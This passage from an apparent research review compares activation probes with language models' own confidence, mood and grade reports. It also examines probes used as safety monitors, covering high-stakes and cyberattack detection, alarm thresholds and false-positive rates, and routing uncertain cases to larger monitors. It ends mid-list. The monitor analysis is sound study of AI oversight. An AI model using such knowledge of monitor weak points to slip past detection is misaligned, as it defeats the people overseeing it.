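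Miao and Ungar also compared two difference-of-means directions, one for high minus low stated confidence and one for high minus low accuracy. With the rating-only prompt, their cosine reached +0.26. With the joint prompt it fell as low as −0.63, so the activations associated with high confidence resembled those associated with low accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination, and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of confidence. But in the joint prompt they told the model to give its rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, so the directions were opposed before the model had written any reasoning. The wording of the request may therefore matter more than the reasoning.

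### Steering ratings toward the reading

Miao and Ungar then used the probe to correct the ratings:

1. The probe estimates the model's accuracy on a question from the activation at the end of the prompt. Isotonic regression, fitted on validation questions, turns the estimate into a calibrated target.
2. On the validation questions, they steer the model at 41 strengths and record the average confidence it states at each.
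3. For each test question, they look up the strength that should produce the target, steer the model while it rates its confidence, and average 50 ratings.

The model solves the problem in a separate run, so steering cannot lower its accuracy. On MATH problems, the correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

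Only the steered ratings benefited from labelled validation questions. When Shi and colleagues gave that benefit to both their linear probe and the measures based on the model's output, Platt scaling cut the probe's lead in Brier score over the best of those measures from 0.024 to 0.003. Steering also adds no information about correctness, because it makes the model output a number that the probe has already supplied. Anyone with access to the activations could use that number directly.

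### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the source of the confidence ratings given by Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and then instructions to rate confidence in the answer. The model's attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so the activation at the line break cannot reflect the request for a rating.

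Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final token, where the model outputs the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues also copied the line-break activation from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, which lowered the rating. Copying in the other direction raised it, and copying between questions with similar ratings had less effect.

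Kumaran and colleagues then blocked attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt, stopping the final token from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it finishes, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked. They describe this as the main route rather than the only one because the interventions had only partial effects.

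The stored evaluation contains more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures of that probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Probes could also read confidence at tokens where steering had no effect, so here too, decoding a quantity doesn't show that the model uses it.

Because Gemma's rating evaluates one particular answer, it can differ from a probe reading taken before the answer even if both are accurate.

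### Correctness or commitment

A model's stated confidence may also reflect its commitment to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. For the probability of the answer's tokens, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

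Even if ratings tracked only correctness, they could predict a model's decision to withhold an answer better than they predict whether the answer is correct. If a model withheld every answer rated below some threshold, its ratings would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the answer's probability could predict. In four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This argument holds only if the answer's probability captures most of the evidence about correctness.

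Probes on Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. Just after the answer, before any mention of the decision, one probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, no better than combining the model's two ratings with its answer probability.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that in the models and task it studied, stated confidence is a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible. The ratings collected by Ghosh and colleagues fit that description, since 87% of them were 90 or higher on a scale from 0 to 100. In more than a quarter of those cases, the same model chose to pass when a wrong answer would lose it points. The correlations among numerical ratings, five verbal labels and the choice to pass ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. These weak correlations conflict with Kumaran's finding that ratings predict commitment, although the Qwen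 models were much smaller and their numerical ratings hardly varied. Any comparison between a probe and the model's confidence therefore depends on how the researchers asked for that confidence.

### Training a model to state the reading

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models that reason in writing, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a logistic probe on the activation between the reasoning and the answer, using answers to 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table compares the probe with Qwen's stated confidence on four factual datasets and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

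| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MATH-500 | 94% | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

On the factual datasets, the probe was better calibrated than the model's own ratings and ranked answers better, in both models. However, it mainly identified which questions the model could answer. When Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 from counting how often the model gave each answer.

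Xi and colleagues then trained models to state the probe's value themselves. They drew 20 answers per question, replaced the confidence written in each with the probe's reading, and discarded examples whose wording clashed with the new number. They fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited answers. Without the probe, the fine-tuned Qwen had an average ECE of 0.113 on the three new factual datasets, compared with 0.542 for the original. The same training without replacing the numbers gave 0.522. Using each question's average reading as the label lowered the ECE from 0.113 to 0.099.

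Correcting the original ratings with isotonic regression worked even better on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.013 compared with 0.024 for the fine-tuned model. But when Xi and colleagues applied the same correction to the new datasets, the ECE was 0.274. So a simple rescaling may be enough when labelled examples of the same kind of question are available, but the probe does better on new kinds.

ConfTuner achieves a similar improvement without a probe by training the final rating directly on whether answers were right. On the new datasets, its ECE was slightly higher than that of the model trained on probe readings (0.125), but its Brier score was better (0.136, compared with 0.147). Its ratings were less consistent with the model's reasoning. When the reasoning mentioned a confidence level, the final rating differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model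 trained on probe readings.

Training on empirical accuracy gave an ECE of 0.227 on the new datasets, even though empirical accuracy was a more accurate label than the probe reading. To find out why, Xi and colleagues separated the order of the labels from their values. Labels with the probe's order and the values from empirical accuracy gave 0.145, while labels with the order from empirical accuracy and the probe's values gave 0.233, so the order mattered more. They suggest that the probe's order reflects information in the activations that a model can learn to use on new questions, while empirical accuracy also contains variation that a model can only memorise question by question. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

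Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model detected mistakes that the model made consistently. The probe's average reading was 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options.

### Good ranking with the wrong scale

On MATH-500, the TriviaQA probe ranked answers far better than the stated confidence did, but its ECE was almost nine times as high. An ECE of 0.398 at 94% accuracy means most readings were much too low, and their average was roughly 0.55. The change in accuracy from TriviaQA cannot be the whole cause, because that change is much larger on SimpleQA, where the probe's ECE was only 0.075. Anyone using such a probe on mathematics has to refit its scale on mathematics answers first.

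The stated confidence looks well calibrated on MATH-500 mainly because the model states high confidence and is nearly always right. Its Brier score was 0.052, and a constant prediction of 0.944 would score 0.053. The Brier score separates these two properties:

Brier = calibration term − resolution + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Here ȳ is the overall accuracy. The calibration term is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Resolution is the mean squared difference between each bin's accuracy and ȳ, so it is zero for a measure that gives every question the same confidence. Ghosh and colleagues calculated these terms for 842 questions after calibrating each measure.

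| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy, which gave it the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. Agreement among sampled answers had the best Brier score, but it takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. A probe is a compromise that takes little computation.

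### Ratings of mood

Researchers cannot check a model's ratings of its own mood against anything like a success rate. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with readings from probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, without taking a position on whether models experience anything. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every turn, they used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was.

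Each probe was a rescaled difference-of-means direction, built from responses written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. Martorell and Bianchi took one reading before the question, averaged over the model's response, and another after the question, at the token from which the model outputs its rating.

| Across 32 pairs of model and mood | Before the question | After the question |
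|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant positive link | 13 | 19 |
| Rating variance explained in those pairs | 2.0% | 13.6% |

Over the ten turns, the readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average while the ratings rose.

Asking for a rating moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position in the next ordinary turn. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as much, so the shift may have little to do with mood. Both questions require a bare number as the answer, and the activation may partly reflect preparation to output a digit. The later reading also comes from the token that produces the rating, so it could reflect the rating itself.

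The ratings were rarely specific to the mood in the question. A rating was linked most strongly to its own probe in only nine of the 32 pairs, and picking one of the four probes at random would give eight on average. A finer comparison showed modestly stronger links with the matching probe. In Llama 8B, though, the wellbeing rating was linked much more closely to the interest probe than to the wellbeing probe.

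Steering along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs, which suggests that models use some of this information. Martorell and Bianchi also steered two of the models along 20 random directions, and only four of the eight probe effects in those models were larger than all the random ones. Ratings did not match the earlier reading better in larger models. An advantage of using a probe to track a state during a conversation is that reading activations does not change them.

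### Grades that the output misstates

Checking probe readings and model ratings against human grades gives a firmer comparison. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, asked four models that accept images to grade pictures with a single digit. The tasks covered age groups, the severity of diabetic eye disease, the decade of a photograph and its quality. Linear probes ranked the images well, with Spearman correlations of up to 0.938 for age and about 0.76 for eye disease. The models' own digits, given in reply to a simple prompt, were 16 to 77 percentage points less accurate than the probes. The table shows the accuracy for one model, Qwen2.5-VL.

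| Task | Digit, simple prompt | Digit, detailed prompt | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 57% | 60% | 78% |
| Eye disease | 16% | 83% | 91% |
| Decade | 28% | 48% | 62% |
| Photo quality | 37% | 45% | 67% |

For eye disease, a prompt that explained the grades closed most of the gap between the model's ratings and the probe's, without any change to the model. With the simple prompt, accuracy was below the 73% that always answering "no disease" would achieve. The detailed prompt also changed what the probes could read. After a neutral prompt, their correlation with eye-disease grades was only 0.26 to 0.37, so much of the graded information became readable only when the model was prompted for it. For the decade of a photograph, a gap remained in every model. With the detailed prompt, Qwen3-VL was right 27% of the time and its probe 69%.

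Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the output layer, which scores each token by multiplying the final activation by that token's vector. Only about 1% of the probe's direction lies within the space spanned by the vectors for the five grade digits. This is weak evidence, because even a random direction in the 3,584-dimensional activation space would have only about 0.14% of its squared length there. Later layers can also move information from the probe's direction into the digits' directions before the output.

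### Unreported information or a different quantity

A probe and a rating can disagree because the model fails to report information in its activations, or because the two numbers measure different things. When researchers know the outcomes, the best evidence for a failure to report is that the probe ranks cases more accurately than the rating does, since rescaling a rating cannot change its order. On the three new factual datasets, Xi and colleagues' probe averaged an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for Qwen's stated confidence. A classifier that used the rating, the length of the reasoning, signs of hesitation and the answer's probability reached 0.70. So the activations contained information about correctness that neither the rating nor these features captured. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that linear probes consistently did better than stated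 confidence across three domains.

The comparison still gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from 10,000 labelled questions and the model had no such training for its ratings. The fine-tuned models show that a model can learn to state much of this information, and the eye-disease results show that a clearer question is sometimes enough. A poor rating may therefore result from the prompt or the training, so researchers should try better prompts before concluding that a model cannot report a quantity.

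Kumaran's results support the other explanation for confidence, because a number that predicts commitment may accurately reflect something other than correctness. Probes can also measure something other than their label. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a fixed probe's reading moved with the answer Qwen2.5-7B kept in conversations. Ghosh and colleagues found that a word-based TF-IDF classifier matched or beat their probe in nine of 11 factual tests at the earliest layer where the probe worked. At its best layer, the probe beat the classifier in all 11, so it was probably measuring more than the words alone.

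None of these studies compares a probe for harm severity with the model's own severity ratings. Such a comparison would need human grades for the same cases, several wordings of the rating question, and kinds of harm that were absent from the probe's training data. If the probe matched the human grades better than the model's ratings did under every wording, it would be adding information. Combining the two could work better than either alone if they matched the grades equally well but made different mistakes.

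## Direct comparisons of graded and categorical training targets

Most studies so far have used only one kind of training target. Testing whether the choice matters requires training several probes on the same activations and changing only the target, for example from a number to "high" or "low". Few researchers have done this, and the better target has depended on the quantity being read. Logistic probes were better calibrated for right-or-wrong labels, ridge probes for a continuous confidence value, and a mix of classification and regression for numbers of very different sizes. No such comparison seems to exist for harm severity.

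### Semantic entropy cut in two

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. Researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and says Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. With natural logarithms, H is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they were all different. A model that said Sydney every time would also score 0, because H measures consistency and not correctness.

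Sampling ten answers per question is expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. They first turned each score into "high" or "low", choosing the cut that minimises

Σ_low (Hᵢ − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (Hᵢ − H̄_high)²

H̄_low and H̄_high are the mean scores on each side of the cut. For six questions with scores of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.8, a cut between 0.8 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.45, while a cut between 0.3 and 0.8 gives 0.62. The rule therefore labels the first four questions "low", and the training labels no longer distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 0.8.

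Kossen and colleagues give two reasons for splitting entropy into high and low at a threshold. They wanted to predict whether an answer is right, which is a yes-or-no question, and they wanted a simple comparison with probes trained on correctness. They add that a logistic probe still outputs a probability, which preserves finer distinctions. That probability is the chance that the entropy is above the threshold, so it can rank questions but doesn't estimate the entropy itself.

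They also tried splitting the questions into equal halves, which worked slightly worse. Soft labels, made by passing the entropy through a sigmoid centred on the cut, brought no improvement in early tests. For some models' longer answers, they dropped the training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy. This mild version of training on extremes helped a little. They did not compare any of these probes with plain regression on the entropy. Their tests used AUROC against yes-or-no outcomes, so they did not measure how accurately a probe predicted the amount of entropy.

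The main finding is that, on tasks missing from the training data, the entropy probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained on correctness, by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC. On familiar tasks, the two were about equal.

Some researchers still convert the score to a binary label. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) splits it at the median, and *KA2L* (2026) chooses a threshold using squared error. As the theory of median splits predicts, each binary label holds less information than the original score, though more examples can make up for the loss.

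### Soft labels and a regression test

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) compares probes trained on a graded score and on the same score cut into two classes. The method samples answers, groups them by meaning, and turns the groups into a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" added. The score s is the probability the model gives its original answer. One logistic probe was trained on s itself, as a soft label, and another on labels of 0 or 1 made by cutting s at 0.5. Training on soft labels moves the probe's readings toward s. With the cut, a group of answers that all score 0.7 all get the label 1, so the probe's readings for them move toward 1, which is overconfident if only 70% of those answers are right.

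The probes were trained on TriviaQA. On other TriviaQA questions, the soft-label probe had a Brier score similar to that of a probe trained on correctness labels. On a second dataset, Natural Questions, the soft-label probe did substantially better than both the correctness probe and a semantic entropy probe, although it was trained without correctness labels.

Soft labels may have helped here and not in the earlier tests because the Brier score, unlike AUROC, depends on how accurate the values are. The labels also differed. Cao and colleagues' score is itself close to a probability of being right. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, its Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.120 for semantic entropy rescaled from 0 to 1. The semantic entropy probe is therefore a weak baseline, since its output was not meant to be a probability of being right.

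*Invisible Entropy* (2025), a study of watermarking generated text, compared classification with regression for predicting entropy, here the model's uncertainty about the next token. A small network trained to classify tokens as low-entropy or not was more accurate on all three datasets than one trained to predict the entropy value. But the scoring favoured the classifier, which only had to choose between two classes, while the regression output had to fall in the correct bin of width 0.3. A prediction of 0.29 for a true value of 0.31 therefore counted as a mistake. A fair test would apply the classifier's threshold to the regression output.

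### Right-or-wrong labels and a later confidence

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* contains a cleaner comparison. The study saved activations from five open models, with about 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after each model answered a question. It trained a logistic probe on the later activations to predict whether the answer was right, then used that probe's readings as the training target for a second probe, which received only the activations from before the answer. If the second probe works, a user gets some of the benefit of the later reading without waiting for an answer.

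The study tried several forms of probe with 600 training examples in each domain. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Activations | Target | Probe | Facts | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before answer | Right or wrong | Logistic | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.275 |
| Before answer | Right or wrong | Ridge | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.331 |
| Before answer | Right or wrong | One hidden layer | 0.354 | 0.442 | 0.461 |
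| After answer | Right or wrong | Logistic | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| After answer | Right or wrong | Ridge | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| After answer | Right or wrong | One hidden layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| Before answer | Later confidence | Logistic | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.297 |
| Before answer | Later confidence | Ridge | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.250 |
| Before answer | Later confidence | One hidden layer | 0.337 | 0.397 | 0.492 |

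Logistic probes did best on right-or-wrong labels, and ridge probes did best on the later confidence. Standard logistic regression accepts only categories, so for the later confidence it was presumably trained on a version divided into categories. The larger probes did much worse everywhere, which the study attributes to overfitting. A probe whose predictions all have near-certain confidence but are right only half the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.5.

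Most of these errors are large. The study balanced its data so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set, so a constant reading of 0.5 would have an ECE of at most 0.15, lower than 25 of the 27 figures in the table. The probes do rank answers better than chance, which a constant can't do. But the table mostly shows how overconfident each probe is before any rescaling, and Platt scaling could shrink the gaps between probes or change their order.

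The most relevant comparison for graded targets is between the first and eighth rows. Both probes read activations from before the answer, and replacing the right-or-wrong label with the later confidence as the training target lowered the ECE in all three domains. In the study's main experiment, the AUROC also rose, from 0.696 to 0.731 for facts, from 0.628 to 0.696 for logic and from 0.634 to 0.652 for mathematics. Rescaling can't explain this increase because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the answers.

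A likely reason is that right-or-wrong labels are noisy. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right, the label records a single outcome, while the later reading may be close to 0.7. Xi and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained models to state probe readings instead of empirical accuracy.

The study also reports that training on 25 examples of later confidence worked better than training on 25 right-or-wrong labels. This comparison understates the data needed, because the probe that supplied the later confidence was itself trained on the full training set. The advantage mostly carried over to new datasets in the same domain, but not to other domains.

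### Numbers of very different sizes

Squared error works badly when targets can be as small as 0.01 or as large as 10,000. A 10% error on 10,000 adds 1,000,000 to the total, while a 10% error on 1 adds 0.01, so the fit depends almost entirely on the largest numbers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes this problem in trying to read a number from a model's activations before the model has written it.

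Llama-2-7B received a series of numbers as text and generated 100 continuations. The probes' targets were the mean and median of these continuations and the number the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. The probes read the activations of the last eight layers at the last token of the series. Llama-2 writes one digit per token, so the size of a number is settled only when the model places the decimal point or stops. An accurate probe therefore has to anticipate several tokens.

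Their probe splits the job between two small networks. A classifier predicts the power of ten, and a regression network predicts the number divided by that power. For −347, the classifier should answer 2 and the regression network −3.47. The final reading combines the three likeliest powers:

y = Σₖ pₖ · rₖ · 10ᵏ

Here pₖ is the probability of power k and rₖ is the regression output for it. On data that mixed series of different scales, the classifier predicted the right power more than 90% of the time.

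Piskorz and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary regression network on series with values between −1 and 1. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Target | Classifier plus regression | Regression | Regression on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest-token number | 0.0150 | 0.0255 | 0.0400 |
| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |
| Median | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |

The combined probe cut the error by about a third or more, even on the narrowest range studied. Some of the gain could come from the probe's size, since it has two networks of about 17 million weights while ordinary regression has one. A larger regression network would have been a useful control.

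The probe also did more than summarise the input. Guessing the average of the series gave an error of 0.065 for the likeliest-token number. The probe for the mean predicted the true next value of the series with an error of 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 from averaging the model's 100 continuations.

### Reading the spread

A single number does not say how uncertain the model is. Piskorz and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes to predict quantiles, the values below which a given share of the continuations fall. For a share τ, a reading q and a continuation y, they minimise the pinball loss:

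max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y))

With τ = 0.95, a reading that is too low incurs 19 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Raising q lowers the loss by τ per unit for each continuation above q and increases it by 1 − τ per unit for each one below. These effects cancel when a share τ of the continuations lies below q, so the τ-quantile minimizes the expected loss.

Seven such readings, from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile, give a rough outline of the whole distribution. Across four scales of data, the intervals meant to contain 50% of the continuations contained 48% to 53%, the 90% intervals contained about 91%, and the 95% intervals contained 95% to 96%. These figures describe the model's own continuations, so they do not measure how often the true next value falls inside an interval. They are also averages, and intervals that contained every continuation for half the inputs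 and 80% for the rest would also average 90%. But the predicted spread rose and fell with the actual spread, which is evidence that the probes do more than get the average right.

The calibration was worse on new kinds of data. On real series, such as records of births and airline passengers, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of continuations when the probe was trained on series from the same collections, 82.1% when the collections were not in its training data, and 67.7% when it was trained only on artificial series.

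### Bins that keep track of distance

Predicting the length of an answer poses a similar problem, because a few answers are extremely long. *Don't Stop Me Now* (2024) sorted the remaining length into ten equal bins between 0 and 512 tokens, much as later work did for progress through an answer. Bins limit the influence of very long answers, but the usual classification loss is −log p for the correct bin, which is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to a bin one away or eight away.

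*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) deals with both problems by spreading each label over several bins, with less probability for bins farther from the true length. The predicted length is the expected value over the bins, and the training loss penalizes errors in both the distribution and this value. Another option is to keep regression but use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (2026) uses this loss for its regression predictors and trains another predictor on soft labels over 100 bins.

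*Decoding-based Regression* (2025) proposes predicting a number as a sequence of digits, which needs far fewer classes than giving each value its own class. For example, three digits with ten options each cover 1,000 values. Like the magnitude classifier, these designs use categories to read an amount, so a categorical target can still produce a graded reading.

### Ordered grades

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* makes the widest comparison of probes for human-assigned grades. It uses 6,049 essays by language learners from nine collections in seven languages, with levels from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). The probes, all trained on the same activations, were a linear regression, an ordinal model with learned cut points, a logistic classifier, and two networks with a hidden layer, one for regression and one for classification.

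The comparison used two scores, quadratic weighted kappa and macro-F1. Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises each mistake by the square of its distance in levels. Macro-F1 counts only exact matches and gives every level equal weight. The table averages the best-layer results over six of the seven models. It omits Gemma, whose published figures are identical for the ordinal and logistic probes, perhaps because of a copying error.

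| Probe | Kappa, same collections | F1, same collections | Kappa, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Ordinal | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Logistic classifier | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Regression network | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Classification network | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Classifiers were clearly better than regression at predicting the exact level, but their kappa scores were close. To see why the two scores can disagree, suppose an essay is equally likely to be A1 or B1, which are two levels apart. Regression predicts A2, which is always one level off, so its average squared error is 1. A classifier picks A1 or B1 and is right half the time, but it is two levels off the other half, so its average squared error is 2.

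Every probe's kappa fell by about 0.2 or more on a new collection, far more than the gap between any two forms. A simple model that used only essay, sentence and word length scored 0.34 on new collections, so the activations added little there. The study concludes that the probes had learned features of each collection, such as its topics and language.

In experiments on search results, Yan and colleagues turned a classifier's output into one score by taking the expected grade, Σₗ l·P(grade = l), a method that could transfer to probes. On all three of their datasets, this score had a slightly lower mean squared error than the output of a network trained directly on squared error (0.538 compared with 0.541 on Web30K). So a classifier can give a good graded reading, as long as the grades are close to evenly spaced.

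They then trained for grades and order together:

loss = (1 − α) · grade loss + α · ranking loss

The ranking loss compares pairs of documents for the same search and grows when the higher-graded one gets the lower score. On Web30K, adding it to the classifier improved the ranking and left accuracy about the same (60.3% compared with 60.2%). Adding it to squared-error regression also improved the ranking but lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 54.6%.

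For a severity probe, the equivalent of a search would be a topic. If training compared only cases on the same topic, recognising the topic would not help the probe. That shortcut probably hurt the essay probes.

### The gap for harm

Researchers who train harm probes have had little chance to compare graded and categorical targets, because their datasets rarely grade severity. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on three large safety datasets. Two of them sort harms into 12 or 14 categories, but these are kinds of harm, such as violence or self-harm, not levels of severity, and the study reduced all the labels to harmful or benign. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several ways of combining activations from different tokens, but each probe ends in a sigmoid, as a yes-or-no classifier does.

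The essay study is probably the closest guide to how these methods would perform on harm severity. Like severity, language proficiency is a human judgement on an ordinal scale, with few cases at some levels and a strong link to topic. The study suggests that classifiers would identify exact severity grades better than linear regression, and that all the methods would lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of harm. But this is one study of text-embedding models, and its results might not carry over to severity, because the severity of a harm depends on events that the text may not mention, whereas a reader can judge proficiency from the essay alone.

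Linear regression's assumption of equal steps is also hard to defend for severity. Vei and colleagues expect annotators to agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and that financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience, but to disagree about how much worse each is.

A direct test would train all these forms and a plain harmful-or-harmless probe on the same activations and the same graded cases. It would need the same topic controls as any test of a severity probe, and separate results for the top grades. It would also need to give every probe the same number of labelled cases, because grading severity takes an annotator more effort than answering yes or no, and graded targets are worth using only if they justify that extra effort.

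## Monitors at a fixed threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when a reading passes a threshold. The threshold determines both the detection rate (the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that do). These two rates are the monitor's operating point. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most dangerous cases at the false-positive rate its operator will accept.

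### Detecting high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. These conversations include harmful requests as well as honest questions, such as a patient asking about a drug.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples and rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The study discarded examples rated 4 to 7 and those with low confidence, labelled the rest low-stakes (1 to 3) or high-stakes (8 to 10), and trained a yes-or-no probe with attention pooling. It tested the probe on six existing datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o rated these too, and the study again discarded the middle ratings and made half the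 cases in each dataset high-stakes.

The best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic examples. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a monitor with 8 billion parameters, because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed.

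At these rates, most alarms in ordinary use would be false. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, 100,000 conversations would yield 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The study concludes that neither its probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. It suggests using probes as a first filter, with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, and running a second check on whatever they flag.

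The calibration curves lay mostly above the ideal line, so the probes underestimated the stakes. Calibration was especially poor on the mental health posts, where the probes also ranked cases badly. Even perfect calibration on these datasets would not carry over to real traffic, because half of the test cases are high-stakes. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, a reading of 0.9 that is correct on the balanced data means a true chance of about 8%, by the same odds calculation as for a confidence probe on a harder dataset.

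### What happens to middling cases

The training and test data both exclude conversations rated 4 to 7, so the results don't cover moderate stakes. A probe trained on extremes can jump from near 0 to near 1 within a few rating points, so a conversation rated 5 might get almost any reading.

This affects the number of alarms as well as the meaning of the score. Suppose 20% of conversations have moderate stakes, and 15% of those pass the threshold, compared with only 1% of clearly low-stakes conversations. Out of every 100 conversations, the moderate ones would set off three alarms and the low-stakes ones fewer than one. An operator who knew only the measured false-positive rate of 1% would not expect the extra alarms.

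People also disagree about the grades. When the researchers rated 20 cases from each dataset, two raters differed by 1.7 points on average. With the scale split at 5 into high and low, they agreed in 78% of cases, although the filter had already removed the cases GPT-4o classified as ambiguous. They agreed with GPT-4o's labels more often, in 87% of cases.

A simple test would be to run the discarded cases through the probe and check whether its readings rise steadily from grade 4 to grade 7. The ratings already exist, so this would take little work. A steady rise would be evidence that the yes-or-no training had produced a usable graded score, at least for stakes as GPT-4o judges them.

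### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

With a graded score, an operator can also set two thresholds and send the cases between them to a more expensive monitor. The high-stakes study chose these cases by taking the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, then averaged each one's probe score with the larger model's score. It used the median instead of 0.5 because the probes were poorly calibrated, so their mistakes were not necessarily most common near 0.5.

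On the test data, sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model gave about the same AUROC as using that model on every case. But the median is a reasonable guess at the boundary only because half of the test cases are high-stakes. If 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and the rule would send the larger model cases that were never in doubt. The researchers do not recommend this rule for deployment, where they expect high-stakes cases to go on to further checks.

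Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set the thresholds by counting errors. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products. The routing rule for a score s is:

- if s is at or below the lower threshold, let the request through;
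- if s is at or above the upper threshold, flag it;
- if s is between the two, ask a larger model.

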